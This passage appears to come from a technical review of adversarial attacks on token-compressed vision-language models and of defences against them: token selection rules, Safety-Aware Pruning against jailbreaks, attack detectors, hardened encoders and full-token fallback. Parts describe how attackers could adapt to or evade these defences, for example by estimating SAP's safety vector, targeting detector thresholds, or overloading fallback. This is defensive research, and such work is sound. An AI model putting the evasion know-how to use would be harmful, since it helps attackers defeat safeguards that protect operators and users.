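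Neither defence preserves much of the accuracy that LLaVA gains from the image. LLaVA answers 44.3% of questions correctly without the image. Under CAGE at 64 tokens, robustness-aware selection keeps 17% of the accuracy the image adds above that baseline, the random pool keeps 9%, and none remains without a defence.

Much of the remaining loss also occurs without compression. The uncompressed model reaches only 49.4% under the same attack, and robustness-aware selection matches that figure with 128 or 192 tokens. On this benchmark, the method seems to remove most of the loss that compression adds at those token counts.

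Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not redesign CAGE to attack either defence. Both defences depend on random choices, which an attacker can sometimes average over, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did with defences for image classifiers. The gains in the table are therefore best read as upper estimates.

### Comparing shifted views of the image

Li and colleagues designed Translation-Consensus Selection (TCS) to counter CIRA, which promotes unimportant tokens in the encoder's ranking. TCS checks whether a token still ranks highly when the image moves slightly. The encoder processes the original image and three copies, one shifted 7 pixels horizontally, one 7 pixels vertically, and one both ways. LLaVA's patches are 14 pixels wide, so each shift moves the image by half a patch and changes where the patch boundaries fall.

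TCS moves the attention scores from each view back to their original positions, ranks the tokens in each view, and averages each token's four ranks. It keeps the K tokens with the best average. Their vectors still come from the unshifted image, so the other views affect only which tokens are kept. The ranks below are invented examples for a budget of 64 tokens.

| | Original | Shifted horizontally | Shifted vertically | Shifted both ways | Average rank |
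|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token that the answer needs | 90 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Token that the attack promoted | 10 | 300 | 250 | 400 | 240 |

Ordinary selection uses only the original view, so it keeps the promoted token and drops the one needed for the answer. TCS ranks the needed token far above the promoted one.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in images altered by CIRA. At a budget of 32, 88% of the promoted tokens reached the top 32 in only one view, and fewer than 2.5% did so in all four. Only 20% of the tokens selected from clean images stayed in the top 32 in every view. With a budget of 192, the share that stayed selected in every view rose to 44%. TCS works because the promoted tokens are even less stable than the ones they replace.

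The next table shows the average rate (%) of compression-specific failures for LLaVA with VisionZip across POPE, TextVQA and MME. The adaptive attack is the version of CIRA that targets all four views at once.

| Visual tokens | CIRA, no defence | CIRA, TCS | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, TCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
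| 64 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| 32 | 26.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 22.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 12.7 |

Against ordinary CIRA, TCS lowers the average failure rate to slightly below the 3.7% caused by the version of CIRA that does not reorder tokens, so TCS evidently cancels nearly all of the reordering. On TextVQA with 32 tokens, it raises accuracy under attack from 26.1% to 45.5%, about the same as on clean images.

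The adaptive attack undoes nearly two thirds of the improvement. The remaining protection is mostly at 64 and 32 tokens. At 192 tokens, the defended model fails about as often as the undefended one. The attack also shows directly that the rankings are vulnerable again. TCS had kept 63% to 71% of the tokens from the clean selection, depending on the budget, but it kept only 7% to 35% under the adaptive attack.

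TCS has little effect on accuracy on clean images. Averaged over the four budgets, it lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on POPE and 0.3 on TextVQA, and raises it by about 0.4 on MME. It helps little against CAGE, because CAGE already does most of its damage under full-token inference, which TCS does not change. TCS lowers CAGE's compression-specific failures from 5.7% to 3.9%.

### Safety-Aware Pruning

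Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP) addresses harmful requests, not wrong answers. Wang and colleagues based it on their theory that pruning removes harmless background and leaves attention concentrated on harmful content. It works on top of an existing compressor in three steps.

1. It looks for "malicious anchors" among the tokens that the compressor kept. Each visual token v receives the score A × (1 − cos(v, v_safe)), where A is the average attention it receives from the words of the instruction. The vector v_safe comes from the model's internal response to a sentence such as "Please answer this question safely and accurately", computed once in advance. The ten tokens with the highest scores become the anchors.
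2. It brings back some of the discarded tokens, chosen at random. They replace the lowest-ranked tenth of the tokens that the compressor had kept, so the budget stays the same.
3. It takes 60% of the attention away from each anchor and divides it equally among the restored tokens. It does this in every layer and attention head while the model writes its answer.

When a compressor prunes 75% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, 144 remain, so SAP exchanges about 14. If the ten anchors held 30% of the attention in some layer, they would keep 12%, and the restored tokens would receive the other 18%, about 1.3% each.

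The labels "malicious" and "benign" are stronger than the method's checks justify. SAP picks ten anchors in every image, even a harmless one, and does not examine the content of the tokens it restores. A harmless image can therefore lose attention on an object that the question is about, which is why the number of anchors matters. Using 20 anchors instead of ten lowered accuracy on MMBench, a general benchmark, from 67.3% to 60.3%.

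With ten anchors, SAP lowered the attack success rate under all five compressors that Wang and colleagues tested. The table gives the average attack success rate over three jailbreak benchmarks and the average utility over four ordinary ones, in per cent. Without pruning, attack success was 54.0% and utility was 64.5%.

| Compressor | Attack success | Attack success with SAP | Utility | Utility with SAP |
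|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| HiPrune | 59.8 | 48.6 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9 | 44.8 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1 | 48.6 | 64.3 | 62.9 |

SAP more than reverses the increase that pruning caused and barely lowers average utility, but the model still complies with nearly half of the harmful requests. The larger reduction reported in the abstract, "up to 62%", comes from a variant that also moves attention away from words in the user's text. With FasterVLM, that variant lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, a drop of 62 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give no utility scores for this variant, so it might also make the model worse at following harmless instructions.

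Token selection accounts for only a small part of SAP's reduction in attack success. With TRIM, restoring background tokens lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 65.9% to 63.9%, while moving attention without restoring tokens lowered it to 53.6%. Doing both lowered it to 52.8%. The restored tokens mainly protect accuracy, since MMBench accuracy fell to 63.2% without them.

Moving attention away from heavily used tokens might also make an uncompressed model refuse more often, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. Their results support SAP as a way to reduce compliance but, without that test, do not establish that it works by repairing damage from pruning. Gu and colleagues instead improved defence against jailbreaks by pruning the visual tokens farthest from the language model's representation of text.

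Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the pruning method nor SAP, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. They argue that such attacks would be resource-intensive because the anchors and restored tokens depend on the compressor, and more than 100 pruning methods exist.

This argument has two weaknesses. CIRA caused failures in four compressors with the same image, so using different compressors does not necessarily stop an attack. The exact wording of the safety sentence also hardly matters, since four versions gave attack success rates within about three points of each other on each benchmark. An attacker with a copy of the open model could therefore probably estimate the safety vector without knowing the operator's wording.

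### How the four compare

The table shows how much accuracy each defence loses at reduced token budgets. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they indicate the size of the loss but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Threat addressed | Extra encoder passes per image | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness-aware selection | CAGE | 4 | −1.5 to −0.7 | No |
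| Stochastic candidate pool | CAGE | 0 | −0.6 to +0.3 | No |
| Translation-Consensus Selection | CIRA | 3 | −0.5 to +0.4, averaged over budgets | Yes |
| Safety-Aware Pruning | Jailbreaks | 0 | −1.4 to +1.0, average utility | No |

No published test covers both wrong answers and harmful ones. An operator who faces both threats would have to combine defences, and nobody has tested whether they work together. SAP could undo part of TCS's selection, for example, because it replaces some selected tokens with random ones.

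### When extra encoder passes cancel the savings

TCS needs three extra encoder passes, and robustness-aware selection needs four. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang, Liu and colleagues timed their defences, but Wang and colleagues measured how much time pruning saves. On a consumer graphics card, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 94.3 milliseconds without pruning and 55.9 with TRIM, which removed 75% of the visual tokens, a saving of 38.4 milliseconds. The extra passes would cancel that saving if each took 12.8 milliseconds for TCS or 9.6 for robustness-aware selection.

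The actual overhead is probably lower. The formula that Yang and colleagues use for language models also fits the encoder, which has 24 layers, 577 vectors of 1,024 numbers and an inner width of 4,096. It gives about 0.19 trillion multiply-add pairs per pass, or 0.38 trillion operations. Pruning with TRIM saves 6.57 trillion operations, so three extra passes would use up about 17% of that saving and four about 23%. If the encoder used the graphics card as efficiently as the language model does, three passes would take roughly 7 milliseconds and four roughly 9. Small networks often use the hardware less efficiently, so an operator should measure the added time before relying on this estimate.

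Three conditions change the balance:

- Milder compression saves less. If the compressor kept half of the tokens, the saving would fall to about 26 milliseconds, and TCS would cancel it at 8.5 milliseconds per pass.
- Longer answers favour the defence, because the encoder runs once per image while a shorter sequence saves some work on every word.
- A busy server pays more for the extra passes. An idle graphics card can process four views side by side with little delay, but under heavy load they displace other users' requests, and heavy load is when the operator needs compression most.

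An operator could instead use the same computing time to keep more tokens. By the timings above, raising the budget from 64 to 128 tokens would add about 6 milliseconds, close to the estimate for TCS. The stronger of the two CIRA versions causes compression-specific failures in 14.2% of eligible questions at 128 tokens without a defence, and in 13.2% at 64 tokens with TCS. The comparison is much the same between 192 tokens without a defence and 128 with TCS, and between 64 without and 32 with. The undefended model with 128 tokens is also 2 to 5 points more accurate on clean images than the defended one with 64. Against an attacker who knows about TCS, an operator would therefore do about as well by compressing less, and TCS is the better choice only if attackers are unlikely to adapt.

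Robustness-aware selection does better in this comparison. It reaches 48.4% under CAGE with 64 tokens, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model with 192 tokens. But the attack was not designed to account for the defence, and TCS also looked excellent under that condition.

SAP needs no extra encoder passes and added only 1.3 milliseconds to TRIM's 55.9. LLaVAGuard, a separate model that filters harmful content, reduced attack success by a similar amount but raised the total to 160 milliseconds, far above the time without pruning. SAP may add more overhead in serving software that relies on FlashAttention, because it has to change individual attention weights.

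### Whether stable tokens are less informative

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the limited gains from their defences to a trade-off. In their view, the tokens that stay stable under small changes are often plain background with little information, so favouring them would discard information needed to answer and substantially lower clean accuracy.

The drop reported in the paper was smaller than this suggests, at most 1.5 points for robustness-aware selection and at most 0.6 for the random pool. The paper does not measure how informative the stable tokens were.

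The scoring formula makes it hard for plain background tokens to outrank informative ones. A background token with a steady attention of 0.001 scores 0.001, while the unstable token B in the earlier example scores 0.04. With β at 2, an informative token falls behind such background only when the standard deviation of its attention reaches about half the mean. How often this happens is unknown.

The results for TCS also count against a strong trade-off. With 32 tokens, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points on all three benchmarks, and with 192 tokens it fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points on all three. Each change is small enough to be chance. If stable tokens carried less information, selecting them should do the most harm at small budgets, where every token matters, but the results don't suggest a substantial loss there. However, TCS measures stability under shifts, and a token that is stable under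 shifts may not be stable under noise.

The loss might not show up on ordinary benchmarks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, randomly pruning 75% of the tokens lowered average utility by only about 1.4 points, so scores on these benchmarks barely fall even when selection ignores how informative the tokens are. TCS also lost little on the more demanding TextVQA, but nobody has published TextVQA results for robustness-aware selection.

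A direct test would start with clean images and measure how much each token's attention varies under noise and how strongly the token supports the correct answer. Li and colleagues already measure support by how quickly the correct answer becomes more probable as the token's vector is scaled up. If the trade-off holds, the tokens whose attention varies least should support the correct answer least.

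Researchers could then run robustness-aware selection on TextVQA at a fixed budget with several values of β, adapting the attack to each. The trade-off would be real if clean accuracy fell steadily as robust accuracy rose, but it would not hold for that compressor if robust accuracy rose over a range of β values while clean accuracy stayed level. The test should include β = 0, which removes the penalty for instability, because averaging attention over four noisy copies may improve robustness on its own.

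## Detecting attacked images and hardening the vision encoder

An operator can also defend the system without changing the token selection rule. A detector can flag suspicious images, and a hardened vision encoder can reduce the effect of small changes to an image. Detection is useful only if the operator has a good response to a flagged image, such as removing part of it or running the model with all its visual tokens.

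### Attention that spreads out

In an ordinary photograph, a few patches receive a large part of the attention from the class token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed that attacks on the encoder tend to spread this attention more evenly. Their detector converts the attention weights into shares that add up to 1, sums the four largest, and flags the image if the sum is below a threshold. For example, if the four largest shares are 0.14, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 in a clean image, and 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04 in an attacked one, the sums are 0.34 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag only the attacked image.

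They set the threshold on 40% of a set of clean and attacked VQA-v2 images and tested it on the rest. In a second test, they set the threshold on VEAttack images and used it to detect CAGE images. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Shares added | Detected | False alarms | Detected, VEAttack threshold | False alarms, VEAttack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 89.2 | 13.7 |
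| 2 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 89.8 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 93.4 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 91.0 | 19.0 | 58.0 | 3.5 |

With four shares, the detector's accuracy was 0.940. With the VEAttack threshold, accuracy fell only to 0.925, but false alarms rose from 3% to 8.3%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a detector based on a single number is brittle. The table supports a milder reading, because the detection rate rose along with the false alarms. The signal therefore carried over from one attack to the other, and only the threshold was misplaced. An operator could set the threshold on clean images alone, which would determine the false-alarm rate in advance and leave only the detection rate uncertain.

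The 3% false-alarm rate may be imprecise. All the rates in the first test are whole percentages, as they would be if it used 100 images of each kind. If it did, three false alarms are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 8%.

### What an alarm is worth

An accuracy of 0.940 describes a test in which half the images are attacked. In service, attacks are probably rare. If a share p of the images is attacked, and the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are right is

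pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked. Among 100,000 images, the detector would catch 91 of the 100 attacked ones and wrongly flag 2,997 clean ones, so about 3% of the flagged images would be attacked. At the rates for the VEAttack threshold, about 1% would be. For half of the flagged images to be attacked, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 1,100.

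The operator therefore cannot block every flagged image, because nearly all of them come from honest users. The detector is more useful where attacks are common. If one in ten images from a suspicious account is attacked, 77% of the flagged images from that account are attacked images.

### Attacks that leave the answer alone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect CAA images and failed. They rotated, blurred or JPEG-compressed each image and measured how far its CLIP embedding moved. This kind of test can expose older attacks that damage the main content of a picture, but the results for clean and CAA images overlapped heavily. Looking for shifts in the model's predictions did no better. Its AUC was about 0.5, meaning it scored a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one about half the time, as guessing would.

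These results are compatible with the success against CAGE because the detectors measured different things on different images. CAGE spreads out the encoder's attention, which the first detector measures. The tests that failed measure changes in the image's overall meaning or in the full-token answer, and CAA leaves both largely intact. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test a detector that measures the encoder's attention.

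Yan and colleagues compared three detectors on the same four attacks:

- Feature Squeezing transforms the image and measures how much the model's score against the correct answer changes.
- Mahalanobis-Max measures how far the encoder's output lies from its usual range on clean images.
- The Multi-Level Activation Trajectory Detector (ML-ATD), their own design, reads the model's internal vectors at ten points in the encoder, the projector and the language model. At each point, it measures how far the image has moved along the line from the average unattacked image to the average attacked one.

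The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 14.7 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| CAA | 2.7 | 46.8 | 53.3 |
| FATA, attention part only | 6.4 | 27.8 | 80.1 |
| FATA | 2.4 | 13.4 | 49.7 |

Feature Squeezing does worse against CAA and FATA than flagging 5% of all images at random, which would catch 5% of the attacks. It fails even though it uses the correct answers, which an operator would not have. This agrees with what Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found. But the other two detectors catch about half of the CAA images, so CAA leaves traces inside the model. The perturbation bound here was 2/255, at which CAA may hardly work as an attack. A larger bound could leave clearer traces.

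ML-ATD has the highest detection rates, but they probably overstate its performance. Yan and colleagues averaged separate results for the three parts of the model, so the rates do not describe a single working detector. They also set the 5% threshold using the test results, and a threshold fixed in advance could produce more false alarms. The 80.1% rate is the least informative because they trained ML-ATD on images from the same attack. Even if the reported rates are accurate, only about 1% of ML-ATD's alarms would be correct when one image in 1,000 came from FATA.

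None of these tests includes an attacker who tries to evade the detector. FATA's content-preserving part has another purpose, but it still cut ML-ATD's detection rate from 80.1% to 49.7%. An attack aimed at the detector would probably lower it further. The sum of the four largest attention shares is also an easy target because it changes smoothly with the pixels.

### Removing suspect regions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the regions that CAA might have altered and then having the model answer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

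| Regions removed | Clean, all tokens | Clean, compressed | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 84.1 | 95.4 | 33.7 |
| Most important, according to LLaVA | 85.0 | 65.5 | 93.5 | 66.9 |
| Least important, according to LLaVA | 95.4 | 83.6 | 91.2 | 34.2 |
| Least important, according to Qwen2.5-VL | 93.6 | 80.6 | 92.3 | 39.8 |
| Random | 94.2 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 40.4 |

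Removing the regions that LLaVA ranks highest raises the compressed model's accuracy under attack from 34% to 67%. In clean images, though, those regions usually contain the answer, so removing them lowers accuracy from 84% to 66%. Removing them from every image would improve average accuracy only if more than about 36% of the images were attacked.

Removing the regions that LLaVA ranks lowest fails as a defence because CAA has already moved the altered regions near the top of that ranking. Using Qwen2.5-VL, which the attack did not target, to choose the regions works no better than removing regions at random. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the two models rank different regions as least informative.

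In the columns for all tokens, removing the top-ranked regions lowers the full model's score by 12.7 points on clean images but by only 1.9 on attacked ones, presumably because the attack has filled the top of the ranking with regions the model does not need. It may therefore be better to remove these regions only from images that a reliable detector has flagged, where the score would drop little. The detectors above are not reliable enough to do this for CAA.

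### Training the encoder against attacks

Hardening aims to protect all images without deciding which ones are attacked. The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues an encoder's training on images that an attack has altered. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes how adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP developed. An early version, TeCoA, trained the image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. TeCoA made the encoder much more robust, but the encoder did poorly on classification tasks outside its training data, and vision-language models built on it were less accurate.

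Schlarmann and colleagues proposed an alternative called FARE in *Robust CLIP* (2024). FARE ignores class labels and trains the new encoder to reproduce the output of the old one. For each clean image x, the training procedure looks for the change δ, within the perturbation bound, that moves the new encoder's output farthest from the original. It then adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. In symbols, it minimises the average over many images of

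max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖²

where g is the new encoder and g₀ the original CLIP encoder. Because g still produces nearly the same vectors as g₀ on clean images, an operator can put it into an existing LVLM and keep the projector and language model. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that this costs little accuracy on clean images.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) replaces CLIP with larger encoders that underwent large-scale adversarial training. Their vectors differ from CLIP's, so the rest of the LVLM has to be trained to work with them. The table gives scores on two of the paper's benchmarks, first on clean images and then under attack at bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Sim-CLIP is another fine-tuned version of CLIP, and G is one of the two large encoders.

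| Encoder | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 / 34.7 / 34.8 / 33.8 | 38.8 / 7.1 / 6.7 / 5.9 |
| FARE | 66.7 / 44.7 / 42.5 / 39.7 | 42.6 / 28.1 / 24.3 / 19.8 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.1 / 45.9 / 40.7 / 36.1 | 42.5 / 32.6 / 27.3 / 19.4 |
| Robust-LLaVA, G | 68.0 / 59.9 / 52.1 / 41.3 | 37.8 / 31.7 / 28.1 / 21.0 |

On benchmark A, the large encoder scores 25 points higher than CLIP under 2/255 attacks and loses less than eight points on clean images. FARE gains ten points under the same attacks but loses nine on clean images, which is more than its description suggests. On benchmark B, the large encoder has no clear advantage over the other two hardened encoders. All three gain more than 20 points under 2/255 attacks, and the two fine-tuned ones also improve on clean images.

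*Robust-LLaVA* also tested the large encoder together with the ordinary CLIP encoder. On benchmark A, the combination recovered the clean score (76.3) but lost nearly all the robustness, scoring 35.1 at 2/255. Adding a robust encoder beside the old one is therefore not enough to harden a model.

These gains are much larger than those of the selection defences, although the benchmarks and attacks differ. They also address the larger part of the problem, which is the damage that CAGE and VEAttack do even without compression.

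### Hardened encoders with the compressor on

The four main attack studies ran their principal experiments on models with ordinary encoders, and there seems to be no published test of a hardened encoder under token compression. The benefit of hardening may not carry over to compressed models, because FARE trains the encoder's output to stay the same under attack, but compressors also depend on the ranking of the tokens.

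Li and colleagues found that CIRA moved the highest-ranked eighth of tokens in the clean ranking down by about half the length of the ranking. Yet the vectors of the top tenth changed by only 12.4%, on a scale where 100% would mean that they pointed in the opposite direction. An encoder could therefore keep its tokens' content nearly constant and still let a compressor discard the wrong ones. However, the encoder computes its attention weights from its internal vectors, so training that stabilises the vectors may stabilise the ranking too.

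The missing experiment would run LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder and with FARE, combining each with VisionZip, DivPrune and FastV at several token budgets. Researchers would need to compute VEAttack, CAGE and CIRA afresh on each encoder, since testing FARE on images prepared for the original encoder would overstate its robustness. They would also need to measure clean accuracy at every budget, because fine-tuning may change the attention that VisionZip relies on. If FARE raised accuracy under CAGE but left CIRA's compression-specific failures as common as before, defenders would have to harden the token ranking separately.

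Training could also include the compressor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend building the compression bottleneck into robustness objectives, but they did not try it. One option would be to train the encoder to minimise the weighted distortion that CAGE tries to maximise:

Σ πᵢdᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the survival probability of token i and dᵢ is its distortion. The training would protect the tokens that the language model is likely to receive, at the expense of those it rarely receives. A second term could penalise changes in the ranking to defend against attacks like CIRA.

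The search for damaging images during training would have to work despite top-K selection. Gu and colleagues built an adaptive attack that optimises the image through their complete pruning rule, which gives researchers a starting point. A fair comparison would train ordinary FARE for the same number of steps and include a compressor not used in training.

### Falling back to all the tokens

A compressed system can also use full-token inference for images that may have been attacked. This corrects only the errors that compression causes, so how much it helps depends on the attack. The table compares LLaVA's percentage accuracy on attacked images with compressed and full tokens.

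| Attack and test | Compressed | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE, VQA-v2, VisionZip with 64 tokens | 43.0 | 49.4 |
| CAGE, TextVQA, VisionZip with 64 tokens | 18.3 | 26.5 |
| FATA, four sets of questions, four compressors with 64 tokens | 73.7 | 89.7 |
| CAA at 32/255, from the region-removal test | 33.7 | 95.4 |

Falling back to all tokens would repair nearly all the damage from CAA but little of the damage from CAGE. But detectors catch CAGE most easily, while CAA and FATA are harder to detect. If ML-ATD caught half of the FATA images and the system answered those with all tokens, accuracy on attacked images would rise by about 8 points, compared with 16 if it caught them all.

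False alarms cost much less here than in a system that blocks images, because an honest user merely waits a little longer. The attention detector reads weights from the encoder, so the system can choose the mode before the language model starts. If it flags a share f of the images, the average time in milliseconds, based on Wang and colleagues' timings of LLaVA with and without TRIM, is

55.9 + 38.4f

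The average time is 57.1 milliseconds with 3% false alarms and 59.1 with 8.3%, so more than 90% of the saving remains. ML-ATD would take longer in its full form, because it uses the last layers of the language model and can raise an alarm only after the compressed run. These are estimates from published timings, and a real server might lose more of the saving by handling requests of different lengths together.

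The clearest sign of an attack like CAA is that the compressed and full-token answers disagree. For LLaVA with FastV on POPE, the published accuracies imply that the two answers differ on 56% to 72% of CAA images and on 9% to 14% of clean ones, provided the model always answers yes or no. Running both modes on every image would take longer than not compressing. An operator could still run both on a random 1% of requests, which would add about a millisecond on average. This would not protect individual users, but a sudden rise in disagreements could reveal a sustained attack.

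Attackers can also use fallback to slow the service down, because any image that triggers the detector takes as much work to process as it would without compression, even if the model answers correctly. The more work a service saves through compression, the easier it is to overload this way. Suppose a server runs at 80% of its capacity and full-token inference takes three times as much work, as in the timings that Yang and colleagues report for LLaVA-NeXT. If attackers replaced an eighth of the normal traffic with images that trigger fallback, the work would rise by a quarter and use up all the spare capacity. With the milder compression that Wang and colleagues timed, they would have to replace more than a third.

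A busy server might turn fallback off, and an attacker could then send the images that fallback was meant to catch. A limit on full-token runs per account would make this harder. Once an account reached its limit, the service could delay that account's flagged images until capacity was free instead of answering them from compressed tokens.
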